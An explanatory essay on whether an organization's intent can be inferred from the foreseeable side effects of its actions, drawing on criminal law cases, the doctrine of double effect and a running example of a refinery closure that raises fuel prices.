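# Inferring an organization's intent from the foreseeable side effects of its public actions

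## Foreseeable, foreseen and intended effects

Inferring intent from side effects means concluding that whoever took an action wanted its predictable results. People reason this way about governments, companies and each other. Criminal courts have had to decide how far a jury may rely on this inference, moral philosophers have long argued over whether expecting a harm differs from aiming at it, and intelligence analysts face the problem when they try to work out what a rival state intends. The question comes up constantly with organizations, because they act in public and on a large scale, and their actions nearly always have effects beyond the announced one. More recently, people have raised it about AI companies' announcements and about AI agents that harmed outsiders while pursuing a task.

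Suppose a fuel company that owns several refineries closes one, saying that the plant needs safety repairs. With less fuel on the market, prices rise, and the company's other refineries earn more on every litre they sell. It is difficult to tell from these facts whether the company closed the refinery to raise prices.

### Goal, means and side effect

A goal is what an agent ultimately wants. A means is something the agent brings about because it leads to the goal. A side effect is any other effect of the action. Suppose the managers shut the plant to replace corroded pipes. A safe plant is their goal, the shutdown is their means, and the price rise is a side effect. Now suppose the pipes could have lasted for years, and the managers shut the plant because they had worked out that a shortage would raise earnings everywhere else. The extra earnings are then the goal, and the price rise is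 a means to them. An intended effect is one the agent acts to bring about, either as its goal or as a means to its goal, so these managers intended the price rise even if none of them cared about the price of fuel for its own sake.

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the philosopher of law Duff distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones by asking whether the action would have failed, at least in part, if the effect had not occurred. If a rival shipped in enough fuel to keep prices flat, shutting the refinery would have failed for managers who wanted a shortage, but not for managers who only wanted sound pipes. The test concerns what intention is, and outsiders will seldom be able to apply it directly because they would have to know what the managers would have counted as failure.

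An agent can want a side effect, as Duff allows, without acting in order to get it. The managers with the corroded pipes may have been delighted by the price rise without having intended it. An intended effect also need only be part of the agent's reason for acting, so the managers may have intended both the repairs and the higher prices. Perhaps the pipes really did need replacing that year, and the managers chose January over May because fuel is scarcer in January and the closure would make them more money.

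### Two steps that accusers merge

A foreseeable effect is one that a reasonable agent in the same position would have expected, whether or not this agent did. A foreseen effect is one the agent expected when it acted. People who accuse the fuel company tend to go straight from "it could have known" to "it wanted this". This combines two inferences, one from foreseeable to foreseen and one from foreseen to intended, and either can fail without the other.

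An organization may fail to foresee an effect that it could have foreseen. For example, an inspector might find a crack on a Friday night, and the plant manager might shut everything down within the hour without anyone thinking to call the trading desk. Any competent analyst would have predicted the price rise, but the manager never thought about it. An organization may also foresee an effect without intending it. The manager might instead call the trading desk, hear that prices will certainly jump, and shut the plant anyway because the crack could kill someone.

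In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court described the common law's historic tendency to presume that people intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do. This presumption treats foreseeable effects as both foreseen and intended. Duff recounts the case of a Mr Steane, who was trapped in Germany with his family when the Second World War began and made radio broadcasts for the Germans because they threatened him and his family. At his trial after the war, the judge directed that a man is taken to intend the natural consequences of his acts, and the court convicted Steane of acting "with intent to assist the enemy". The appeal judges overturned the conviction because what he did was just as consistent with wanting to keep his wife and children out of a concentration camp.

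Parliament later abolished the presumption. Under section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, a court or jury need not infer that a defendant "intended or foresaw" a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of the act. The section therefore blocks the automatic inference of both foresight and intent. Jurors may still infer either, but they must base the inference on all the evidence.

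Inferring intent from a foreseeable effect depends first on whether the person foresaw it, as *Moloney*, a 1985 murder appeal that Duff discusses at length, shows. Mr Moloney won a drunken contest with his stepfather to see who could load a shotgun faster, then fired and killed him. He said that his stepfather had dared him to pull the trigger and that it had never occurred to him that anyone might get hurt. If that was true, he had not foreseen the death, so his intent could not be inferred from foresight. But if he had realized that the gun was pointing at a man six feet away, the judges thought the inference to intent inescapable, because they saw no other reason for him to fire.

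In the refinery case, that last question has a good answer, because whoever made the decision might have wanted the pipes fixed. The strength of foresight as evidence of intent depends on what else could explain the act. Proof of foresight would nearly have settled the argument about Moloney, but it may only begin the argument about the fuel company.

### Four levels of fault

Lawyers have names for the different levels between foreseeable and intended effects. The best-known set is the four levels in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for state legislatures to copy. Antill, in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, calls the scheme dominant in American criminal law, and New Jersey's legislature adopted it in much the same words.

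| Level | In plain words | What it would take at the refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Acting in order to cause the effect | The managers shut the plant so that prices would rise |
| Knowingly | Being aware that the effect is practically certain | They shut it for repairs, sure that prices would rise |
| Recklessly | Knowingly running a substantial and unjustifiable risk | They shut it for repairs that could have waited, aware that a damaging shortage might follow |
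| Negligently | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have noticed it | They never asked what the closure would do to supply |

Purpose corresponds to intended effects, knowledge and recklessness to foreseen effects, and negligence to foreseeable effects that the agent did not foresee. The *Model Penal Code* uses "intentionally" only for purpose. Under this usage, managers who were certain their actions would raise prices, but did not act for that purpose, raised prices knowingly but not intentionally.

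Someone can act in order to cause an effect they think unlikely, so the levels do not form a simple scale of how likely the agent thought the effect was. Managers who shut a refinery hoping to raise prices, while doubting that prices would rise, still acted with the purpose of raising them. Recklessness and negligence, as the code defines them, also depend on more than the agent's state of mind, because both require an unjustifiable risk and a gross departure from how a decent person would behave. In an example from Duff, a man rushing to save a child from falling downstairs drops a valuable vase, knowing that it will probably break. He was not reckless, because he was right to run that risk. Managers who risked a price rise to prevent an explosion could give the same defence.

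Some foreseen effects are hard to classify because they fall between "practically certain" and "a risk". Duff sorts them by how strongly the agent expects them. An agent foresees an effect as certain if they would be amazed should it not happen, as probable if they would bet on it when forced to bet, and as merely possible if they see a real chance of it but expect on balance that it will not happen. Most managers who close a refinery probably foresee higher prices as probable. They would bet on the increase, but imports, a mild winter or a recession could prove them wrong. Under the code, they did not act "knowingly". Duff leaves open whether their expectation should count for as much as certainty.

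### Is foresight a kind of intent, or a sign of it?

The definitional claim is that foreseeing an effect with enough certainty is a way of intending it. The evidential claim is that foreseeing an effect is a sign, strong or weak, that the agent intended it. Suppose an internal email proves that the managers were certain prices would rise. Under the definitional claim, they therefore intended the rise. Under the evidential claim, the email makes it more likely, perhaps much more likely, that they were aiming for higher prices.

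Under the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The American Law Institute's definition for civil injury cases, reprinted in a CALI casebook, likewise covers both purpose and knowledge that a consequence is "substantially certain to result". *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* finds that almost every legal system extends intent beyond purpose in some such way, but describes the House of Lords, formerly Britain's highest court, as reluctant to accept this.

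In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court took the evidential view. Since the 1980s, judges had held that if two people set out together to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit another, the other person was also guilty of the further crime if he had foreseen that it might happen. The court held that this was a mistake and that foresight "may be good evidence of intention but it is not synonymous with it". The case was about foreseeing a possibility, not a certainty, so it is a weaker precedent against the definitional claim than the wording suggests. Certainty did come up in *Moloney*, where Lord Bridge said that foresight belongs to the law of evidence. But he also said that a man who boards a plane solely to escape pursuit, knowing it is bound for Manchester, conclusively shows that he intends to go there. Duff points out that these remarks give incompatible answers.

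It is possible to accept either claim without the other. Jurors who treat foresight as a clue, and never as the thing itself, accept only the evidential claim. The reverse position sounds odder but is coherent. Someone can hold that managers who were certain of the price rise intended it, by definition, and also that their certainty is useless for finding out whether they shut the plant *in order to* raise prices. Anybody who shuts a large refinery knows what will happen to prices, on this view, so honest repairers and profiteers would have written the same email. (The evidential claim has to be about intent in this narrow sense. If certainty already counts as intent, there is nothing left to infer.)

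The difference matters most when more evidence arrives. Suppose a second email says, "We would have to shut it even if prices were going to fall." This nearly clears the managers of intending the price rise if the first email was only a clue to their intent, but it changes nothing for someone who holds the definitional claim, since the managers were still certain prices would rise. Neither claim helps an accuser who can show only that the price rise was foreseeable, because both require that the managers actually foresaw it.

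### Motive and blame

Two other questions get mixed up with intent. One is motive, the further reason behind what someone intends. The House of Lords' *Chandler and Others v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962) concerned six anti-nuclear campaigners who had planned to occupy an airbase at Wethersfield in Essex and stop aircraft taking off for about six hours. Nobody in court doubted that their ultimate aim was to prevent nuclear war, but the judges upheld their convictions. Lord Radcliffe treated this aim as their motive, which explained why they wanted the demonstration but did not alter the purpose for which they sought to enter the base. Lord Reid reasoned that a person can have two purposes in doing one thing, and that having the larger one does not remove the smaller. On either view, a fuel company that engineered a shortage to pay for its workers' pensions would have had a kind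 motive but would still have intended the price rise.

People also use "motive" more loosely, as when they say the fuel company "had a motive" because it stood to gain. This describes only the company's interests. Every fuel company stands to gain from higher fuel prices, including those that close refineries because the pipes are corroded.

Blame is a separate question from intent, because an intended effect may be innocent and an unintended one may be inexcusable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the second case with a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor would not be justified merely because the death was foreseen rather than intended. If the fuel company gave hospitals no warning and made no effort to find replacement supplies, people could fairly condemn it without deciding whether it wanted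 higher prices.

Ordinary language blurs the line between foreseen and intended effects, because the adverb "intentionally" covers more than the verb "intend". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend to poison anyone. Duff thinks the adverb is partly a moral judgement. Saying that someone intentionally caused a foreseen harm means that they must answer for it, but doesn't yet blame them, since they may have a good answer. He thinks the adverb works differently for good effects. Someone who opens a factory in an area of high unemployment, purely because labour is cheap there, does not intentionally benefit the unemployed, even if they clearly foresaw the benefit. So "the company intentionally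 raised prices" may mean that the company aimed to raise them, or only that it knew its actions would do so and owes the public an explanation.

### Five views, and a complication

People who have thought about cases like the refinery have arrived at five main views:

- A side effect is not an intended effect, however clearly the agent foresaw it, and the difference can bear on whether the act was permissible.
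- An effect the agent foresaw as certain, or nearly certain, counts as intended.
- A side effect is evidence about intent, and its weight depends on how well the rival explanations account for it.
- The purpose of an organization is whatever it keeps doing, regardless of what its members say or believe they are trying to do.
- Observers should judge what the organization did, and what it ought to have done, and leave its intent aside.

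These distinctions are all harder to apply when the agent is an organization, because its members may know different things and act for different reasons. An engineer may know only about the pipes and a trader only about the market, while the directors who vote for the closure may each have a different reason. A press officer who attended none of the meetings may then write the announcement. The *Model Penal Code* provides that "person" can include a corporation, which lets a prosecutor ask whether a company acted purposely or knowingly. But the definition does not specify whose knowledge counts, or whether one person's reason for voting is the company's reason for acting.

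## The view that a foreseen side effect is not an intended one

Managers may be certain that closing a refinery will raise prices and still not intend the rise. People who take this view usually trace it to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who argued in a discussion of killing in self-defence that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who strikes an attacker may intend to save their own life but not to kill the attacker.

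Aquinas held that self-defence was unlawful if it used more force than the danger called for. Chappell's *What have I done?* reprints the Latin passage in which Aquinas also forbade private people to intend an attacker's death, even as a way of saving themselves, but allowed soldiers and officers of the law to intend it when acting for the public good.

### Double effect and its four conditions

Later Catholic writers developed this passage into the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect when it would be forbidden as a goal or a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a list of conditions from Joseph Mangan, who wrote in 1949 that a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect if:

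- the action is good in itself, or at least neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

A company that closes a refinery purely to replace dangerous pipes meets the first three conditions. Whether it meets the last depends on how dangerous the pipes were and how badly the shortage hurt people. Michael Walzer, writing about war, added that people who foresee a harm must try to reduce it, even if they must accept some loss or risk themselves.

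In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley concludes that the condition about means should cover only what the agent himself saw as a way to his goal. The paper's example is a pilot who bombs an arms depot because he expects the loss of weapons to end the war. The bombing kills children in a nearby school, and the enemy surrenders only because of their deaths. If a means were whatever in fact produced the good result, the raid would be forbidden because it ended the war, but permissible if it had achieved nothing. Similarly, higher prices might end up paying for the refinery's new pipes without anyone having planned it, in which case they would not be a means.

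Double effect combines the psychological claim that people do not intend everything they foresee with the moral claim that this difference affects what they may do. An observer who just wants to know what an organization intended needs only the psychological claim. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, the philosopher Michael Bratman points out that one can accept the ordinary distinction between intending and foreseeing without giving it so much moral weight. So even if critics such as T. M. Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson are right that intentions do not settle whether an act is permissible, it does not follow that people intend the side effects they foresee.

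### Two bombers and three marks of intention

Philosophers mostly argue about the distinction using an example of two wartime pilots, which has a historical basis. Di Nucci writes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that in June 1940 British authorities required crews to identify and aim at particular targets. By November, Bomber Command had orders simply to aim at the centre of a city.

In Bratman's version, Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside in order to terrorize the population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. After much worry, he has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Philosophers usually stipulate that the two raids kill the same number of children and that the pilots are equally sure of the deaths. Bratman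 thinks only Terror Bomber intends the deaths, because an intention plays three roles in a person's planning and conduct, and only Terror Bomber's attitude to the deaths plays those roles.

First, someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including what time of day to attack and what sort of bombs to use. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy a munitions plant, but he never has to think about how to kill anyone in the school.

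An intention also rules out conflicting plans. Suppose each pilot is considering a troop movement that would help the war effort but would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. Terror Bomber has a reason to reject the movement, since it would ruin his raid. Strategic Bomber has no such reason, and can move the troops and then bomb the plant.

Finally, people adjust their actions to achieve what they intend. If both bombers learn in mid-air that the children have moved to a different school, Terror Bomber will try to find them and bomb them there, while Strategic Bomber will carry on to the plant.

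These marks are probably the best reason to distinguish foresight from intention, even for someone who thinks the two pilots equally wicked. If the enemy knows that a pilot intends children to die, they can predict that he will follow if they move the children, but they can predict very little about what he will do if they know only that he expects the deaths.

Roughley objects to the phrase "merely foreseen" because it makes the pilot sound like a spectator. Someone who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that a hangover may follow, accepts that risk as part of a package and does not just predict it. Strategic Bomber likewise chooses a package in which the plant is gone and the children are dead. His claim that he would not have chosen the deaths in other circumstances is irrelevant to what he chose in these.

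But the distinction still holds despite this objection. Roughley separates what a person aims at from what they accept by asking which part of the package they see as justifying the whole. In his example, Polly wants a foreign party to win an election because its economic policy is the most likely to end the country's poverty. She also believes the party will bring in repressive measures. She hopes it wins and accepts that repression will follow, but nobody would say she hopes for repression. Roughley rejects double effect as a moral doctrine, so he has no stake in defending the distinction for the doctrine's sake.

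The distinction is also weaker evidence about character than people tend to assume. Bratman concedes that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school for the effect on morale if that had been his only way to weaken the enemy. Di Nucci argues from this concession that if the two men would have behaved alike given the same options or the same beliefs about what works, it is hard to see why one should be judged morally better. This seems to me a fair objection to the moral claim, but it doesn't refute the psychological one, because it does not follow that a person intended something from the fact that he would have intended it under other orders.

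### The counterfactual test and where it misleads

A natural test of whether someone intended an effect is whether they would have acted the same way if they had expected it not to occur. Terror Bomber would have stayed at home if he had thought that nobody would die, while Strategic Bomber would have flown anyway. Duff asks a closely related question, whether the action would have failed without the effect.

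The philosopher Jonathan Bennett saw that the answer depends on what else we imagine changing. Suppose we take away Terror Bomber's belief that civilians will die and change nothing else. He still believes, oddly, that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so he flies, and the test wrongly implies that he didn't intend the deaths. Now suppose we also change whatever either bomber would infer from there being no deaths. Strategic Bomber thinks that he cannot destroy the plant without killing civilians. If he believed nobody would die, he would infer that his bombs would miss and cancel the raid, so the test would wrongly imply that he intended the deaths. To get the right answers, we have to hold fixed everything that leads up to the deaths and change only what would have followed from them.

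In the refinery example, we can imagine that a rival's fuel kept prices flat, because this leaves the planned closure and repairs unchanged. It would be a mistake to imagine that prices stayed flat because the plant never shut, since even managers who wanted only new pipes would not have wanted that.

Even a carefully worded test can fail when people have several aims. Chappell describes a bike ride taken for exercise, fresh air, a look at a church hall and a chance to try out a new bike. Chappell would presumably have gone without the church hall, but still intended to see it. A company that wanted both safe pipes and higher prices, and would have closed the plant for either reason alone, could truthfully say it would have closed the plant without the price rise.

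The test can also pick out effects that nobody intended. Chappell would not go cycling without knowing that motorists will try not to kill cyclists, but does not go cycling to make them try. Similarly, a fuel company might be able to afford a long closure only because higher prices at its other refineries will cover the lost sales. It would not have closed the plant if it had expected prices to stay flat, but its aim may still have been to fix the pipes, with the price rise only making the repair affordable. An internal memo with the words "we can only do this if prices go up" would look damning but would be consistent with that aim.

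Regret does not distinguish the two cases either. Each bomber would gladly avoid hurting anyone if he could still achieve his aim, which is destroying the plant for Strategic Bomber and terrifying the population for Terror Bomber.

### How much of an act does the agent intend?

Bennett also raised a problem for the standard example itself, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) summarizes. Terror Bomber needs the enemy to believe until the war ends that the civilians are dead, but he does not need them to be dead. If they came back to life after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. So, strictly speaking, he intends only that they seem dead, and their actual deaths are a side effect.

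Philippa Foot imagined explorers trapped in a flooding cave behind a fat man stuck in its mouth. They dynamite him and explain that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. This excuse sounds like a trick, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if it works, almost anyone can use it. A company that engineered a fuel shortage could say that it intended only to sell less fuel for more money, and that making its customers poorer was an unfortunate side effect. Foot thought that defenders of double effect should reject the explorers' excuse because the death is too close to what the explorers were aiming at to count as a side effect. She admitted that defenders would have trouble saying how close is close enough, which philosophers now call the problem of closeness.

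In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something to serve his purpose, and whether harm came to them as a result, rather than whether he intended the harm. Terror Bomber needs the civilians to be under his bombs, whether or not he needs them dead, whereas Strategic Bomber needs nothing from the children, and his plan would work just as well if the school were empty. Quinn thought that acts like Terror Bomber's are harder to justify because they treat the victims as available for the agent's purposes.

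Fischer and his co-authors reply with a case in which Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam sitting there, so he lies to Sam about some music at the coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Quinn's definition puts Jack in the same category as Terror Bomber, because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to serve his own purpose and Sam died as a result. Quinn could require that the harm come from the very feature of the plan that was useful to the agent. But the useful feature for Terror Bomber was that the civilians *seemed* dead, so that change would take him out of the category too and bring back the question of closeness.

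Quinn's proposal is also difficult to use for inferring intentions, because he defends the moral contrast between the bombers by giving up the claim that Terror Bomber must intend the deaths. An observer could use the proposal to say that a company exploited its customers, but not that it intended their hardship.

Chappell's more useful answer is that intentions are normally public. We can see that a man walking into a bar intends to get a beer. If he has told himself every night for 25 years that he is only looking in for a friend, his wife still knows that he is there to drink. On this account, what someone intends depends on our shared understanding of what counts as a given action. Firing a bullet through someone's head counts as killing them. Unless they have some bizarre belief about guns, a person who knowingly does this intends to kill, even if they tell themselves they are only moving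 a piece of metal.

An effect can be foreseen without being intended. Chappell was certain that the bike ride would slightly alter the local health service's exercise statistics, but did not intend to alter them. Whether an effect is intended also doesn't depend on how soon it follows the action. People who bury a time capsule addressed to the year 2350 intend to dig a hole and to tell the people of 2350 about their lives. They do not intend to supply looters in the twenty-second century, even though that effect would come between the two they intend.

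I find this convincing about bullets and less so about refineries. 

Everyone agrees that shooting someone in the head is killing them, but people don't all agree that closing a refinery is raising prices. Whether it counts may depend on how they describe the closure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the worry that people describe a harm as intended partly because they already disapprove of it. Shared understanding does help against the excuse about selling less fuel for more money, because holding back fuel so that customers will pay more is raising prices, whatever the managers told themselves.

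### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American constitutional law draws the same distinction for legislatures. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked military veterans who passed a civil service exam above non-veterans, including those with higher scores. In 1971 Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score on an exam for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. When she sued, over 98% of the veterans in Massachusetts were men.

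The lower court found that the state had not passed the law for the purpose of discriminating against women. It struck the law down anyway, reasoning that the consequences for women were "too inevitable" to have been unintended. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two. The majority agreed that it would be disingenuous to call the consequences unintended if "unintended" meant unforeseeable. But they held that a discriminatory purpose requires that lawmakers chose a course at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely "in spite of" it.

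The majority supported its reading with evidence as well as a definition. The preference also disadvantaged many men who had never served. The state had always defined veterans in terms that included women, and in 1943 it extended the preference to women in unofficial auxiliary units. In Bratman's terms, lawmakers who wanted to keep women out would not have adjusted the law to let more of them in. Feeney had also conceded that the preference was not a pretext for discrimination, which made her case easier for the state than many others would be. The justices added that if a law's impact had no plausible neutral explanation, the impact alone would show that the law was not neutral.

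Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, argued in dissent that lawmakers who want to help one group may also want to hold back another, and that where the foreseeable impact of a law is so lopsided, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in its choice. He also pointed to an exemption, which lasted until 1971, for jobs "especially calling for women". He thought it showed that lawmakers knew what the preference did to women and cared to soften it only in traditionally female work. The majority thought that the exemption, which dated from 1896, had merely preserved an existing practice of hiring one sex for some jobs. Marshall disagreed with the majority largely over who should bear the burden of proof once the harm is accepted as foreseeable, so he did not need to claim that foresight is intent.

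### What an observer can say about the refinery

On this view, an observer who can prove only that the managers were certain that prices would rise should not say that they intended the rise. To claim intent, the observer has to find signs that the price rise shaped the managers' plans.

Under Bratman's marks, signs of intent could include managers asking their traders which month or refinery would produce the largest price increase, or turning down a cheap offer of replacement fuel because it would have kept prices low. The most telling sign would be what they did when the increase was in danger of not happening. If the company bought up arriving imports to keep them off the market, or kept the plant shut after the pipes were ready, it was behaving like the pilot who follows the children to their new school. Welcoming the imports and reopening on time would make it more like the pilot who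 carries on to the munitions plant.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. The replacement fuel may have been the wrong grade, and repairs often overrun. The absence of signs can also mislead, because a company that wants higher prices may get them on the first day of an ordinary-looking closure and need to do nothing more. In one of Di Nucci's variations on the bomber case, the munitions are stored under the school. Both pilots then fly to the same place, and unless someone moves the children or the munitions, an observer on the ground may never learn which pilot intends to kill the children.

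## The view that an effect foreseen as certain counts as intended

On the opposing view, managers who were certain that closing the refinery would raise prices intended the rise, even if they closed it only to replace the pipes. Lawyers call this oblique intention. The name comes from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who divided intended consequences into two kinds in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). A consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped lead the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if the person foresaw it as likely, but that prospect did not help lead them to act.

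Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel wounded with an arrow on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel shot the king out of hatred, or to rob the body, he intended the death directly. If he was aiming at a stag and had no wish to hurt the king, but saw that he was as likely to kill one as the other, he killed the king intentionally but obliquely. If the danger never occurred to him, the killing was unintentional. Later lawyers kept the term "oblique intention", but they now mostly reserve it for effects that the agent thought certain or nearly certain.

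Bentham also explained that a consequence of an intended act is itself intended when the person knows the relevant circumstances, understands how they bear on the consequence, and does not wrongly suppose that something will prevent it. Refinery managers would meet these conditions if they knew how much fuel the plant supplied and how little spare fuel there was, understood what a shortage does to prices, and did not wrongly expect imports to fill the gap.

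The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, went further and dropped the division into direct and oblique intention. He thought it best, in exact moral or legal discussion, to count as intended every consequence that a person foresees "as certain or probable". He argued that people cannot escape responsibility for a bad consequence they foresaw by pleading that they did not desire it, because they choose the foreseen but unwanted results of their actions along with the wanted ones. He admitted that people usually use "intention" to mean the desired consequences, so he was proposing a better use of the word rather than describing the existing one.

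The standard example for this view is a man who hides a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He knows that the passengers will die if the bomb goes off in mid-flight. Their deaths are neither his goal nor his means, since he would collect the same money if the plane were empty. By Bratman's criteria, he does not intend to kill them. Most people find it intolerable that he could use this as a defense to a murder charge. Lord Hailsham, who used the example in a murder appeal that Duff discusses, held that a person intends his ends, his means and their "inseparable consequences".

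Suppose the bomb is badly made, and the man thinks it has only an even chance of exploding. He is no longer certain that anyone will die, but he is certain that people will die if his plan works. Lord Hailsham's wording still covers him, because it applies to whatever is bound to happen if the man carries out his intention. A test based only on how likely the deaths were would find no intent, because the bomb was unreliable. Similarly, managers who doubt that a regulator will let them close a refinery may still be certain how the closure would affect prices.

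### How English murder law arrived at virtual certainty

English judges took almost forty years to settle how much foresight a murder conviction requires, and Lord Steyn reviewed that history in the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). He began with *DPP v Smith* (1961), in which a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car and killed him. The Law Lords ruled that it was murder if the driver foresaw death or serious injury as likely, and that he must be taken to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. A prosecutor could therefore prove foresight, and with it intent, without showing that the driver had thought about the danger at all. Parliament ended this with section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, and since then jurors have had to decide what was actually in the defendant's mind.

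That left open how likely the defendant must have thought death was. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Law Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but each judge in the majority set a different standard. One required that she knew death or serious injury was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it.

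In *Moloney* (1985), the case of the shotgun contest, the Law Lords ruled that foreseeing a death as merely probable is not the same as intending to kill. But Lord Bridge suggested that judges ask jurors whether the death was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. He meant a consequence whose probability was little short of overwhelming, but jurors could not have known that from the questions.

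Within a year, the Law Lords found fault with the guidance in *Hancock and Shankland* (1986). Two striking miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto a road as a taxi was taking another miner to work, and the block killed the taxi driver. The two men said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the miner. The trial judge put Lord Bridge's two questions to the jurors, who convicted both men of murder. The appeal judges quashed the convictions, and the Law Lords agreed that the questions were misleading because they left out probability.

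Later in 1986 the Court of Appeal heard the case of Mr Nedrick, who had poured paraffin through a woman's front door and set it alight, killing a child. He said he had only wanted to wake the woman and frighten her. Lord Lane wrote a model direction for judges to read to jurors in such cases, and it set the threshold for inferring intent at virtual certainty.

Mr Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull. The prosecution accepted that he did not want to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge gave Lord Lane's direction, but the next morning he told the jurors that they could convict if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. They convicted him of murder, but the Law Lords replaced this with a manslaughter conviction because the judge's phrase had not kept intention distinct from recklessness.

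They kept Lord Lane's direction with one word changed. It is for the rare murder cases in which a judge needs to do more than ask whether the defendant intended to kill or seriously injure someone. As the House of Lords left it, jurors are "not entitled to find the necessary intention" unless they are sure of two things:

- death or serious bodily harm was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" given what the defendant did;
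- "the defendant appreciated that such was the case".

Lord Steyn conceded that the threshold would let some people escape a murder conviction. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team probably did not think that death virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought this acceptable because a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter. He also warned that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law, so even in England we cannot assume that his test for murder applies to other harms.

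### "Infer" or "find"

In *Woollin*, the Law Lords replaced the word "infer" in Lord Lane's direction with "find". Lord Lane had said that jurors who were sure the defendant foresaw a virtually certain death could infer that he intended it. That wording implies that intent is something other than foresight of certainty. Duff, writing before *Woollin*, could not see what else it could be, because the judges had insisted that intention is not desire and the jurors would already have established foresight.

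Lord Steyn made the change because several academic lawyers thought that "infer" made the direction less clear. He also made the definitional claim, writing that under Lord Lane's direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He seems to have relied on this claim when he rejected the Court of Appeal's view that jurors needed to be sure of virtual certainty only if the defendant's act and its consequences were their only evidence of intent. That view makes sense if foresight is evidence of intent, because jurors with other evidence could then accept weaker evidence from foresight. Lord Steyn replied that the view had no basis in any principled account of the mental element in murder.

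But the rest of the direction fits the evidential claim at least as well. The words "not entitled to find … unless" set two conditions for finding intent, but don't require jurors to find it once both are met. Lord Steyn also endorsed the reminder that the decision is theirs, on all the evidence. Hall, in *Woollin*, had previously read *Moloney* as treating foresight only as evidence, except where the defendant foresaw the result as a moral certainty. Hall thought Lord Steyn had in effect rewritten earlier decisions while claiming to follow them, though he allowed that this might put the law on a surer footing.

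The Court of Appeal returned to the question in *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). Yule, in *R v Matthews and Alleyne (2003)*, recounts that the victim, Jonathan Coles, had left a nightclub to find a taxi. The defendants threw him from a bridge into a river, and he died. The trial judge had told the jurors, in effect, that if the defendants appreciated that his death was virtually certain, they intended it. The appeal judges held that this turned a rule of evidence into a rule of law. Jurors may find intent when a defendant appreciated that death was virtually certain, but they do not have to. The judges nevertheless upheld the murder convictions because they thought the mistake had caused no injustice.

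English murder law therefore does not equate foreseeing death as certain with intending it, though in most cases the difference will not affect the verdict. If someone throws a man off a bridge, sure that he will die, jurors will seldom believe any explanation other than that he meant to kill him.

### Purpose, knowledge and wilful blindness in American law

The *Model Penal Code* avoids much of this trouble by separating purpose from knowledge, which it defines as being aware that a result is practically certain. The aircraft bomber kills the passengers knowingly but not purposely. Legislators who want to punish him as a murderer can define the crime as killing "purposely or knowingly", without having to claim that he was trying to kill anyone.

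American states don't all use these words the same way. According to *Frequently Used Mens Rea Terms*, a chapter of an American criminal law treatise, a person who causes a harm does so "intentionally" at common law if they desire it or know that it is virtually certain. The same bomber would therefore have killed intentionally under the common law but not under the code.

People can also try to avoid knowing things. Lawyers speak of wilful blindness when someone suspects the truth and takes care not to confirm it. The *Model Penal Code* deals with this by providing that a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Suppose a manager has strong reason to think that the only other refinery in the region has broken down, and tells his staff not to ring and ask. He counts as knowing about the breakdown unless he sincerely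 believes the other plant is running. (Whether the company then knows it too is a further question.)

The rule covers only facts that already exist, not the results of what someone does. If the manager strongly suspects that prices will rise and refuses to look at a forecast, his refusal does not turn the suspicion into knowledge. He still has to be aware that the rise is practically certain.

### Why jurors may not start from a presumption

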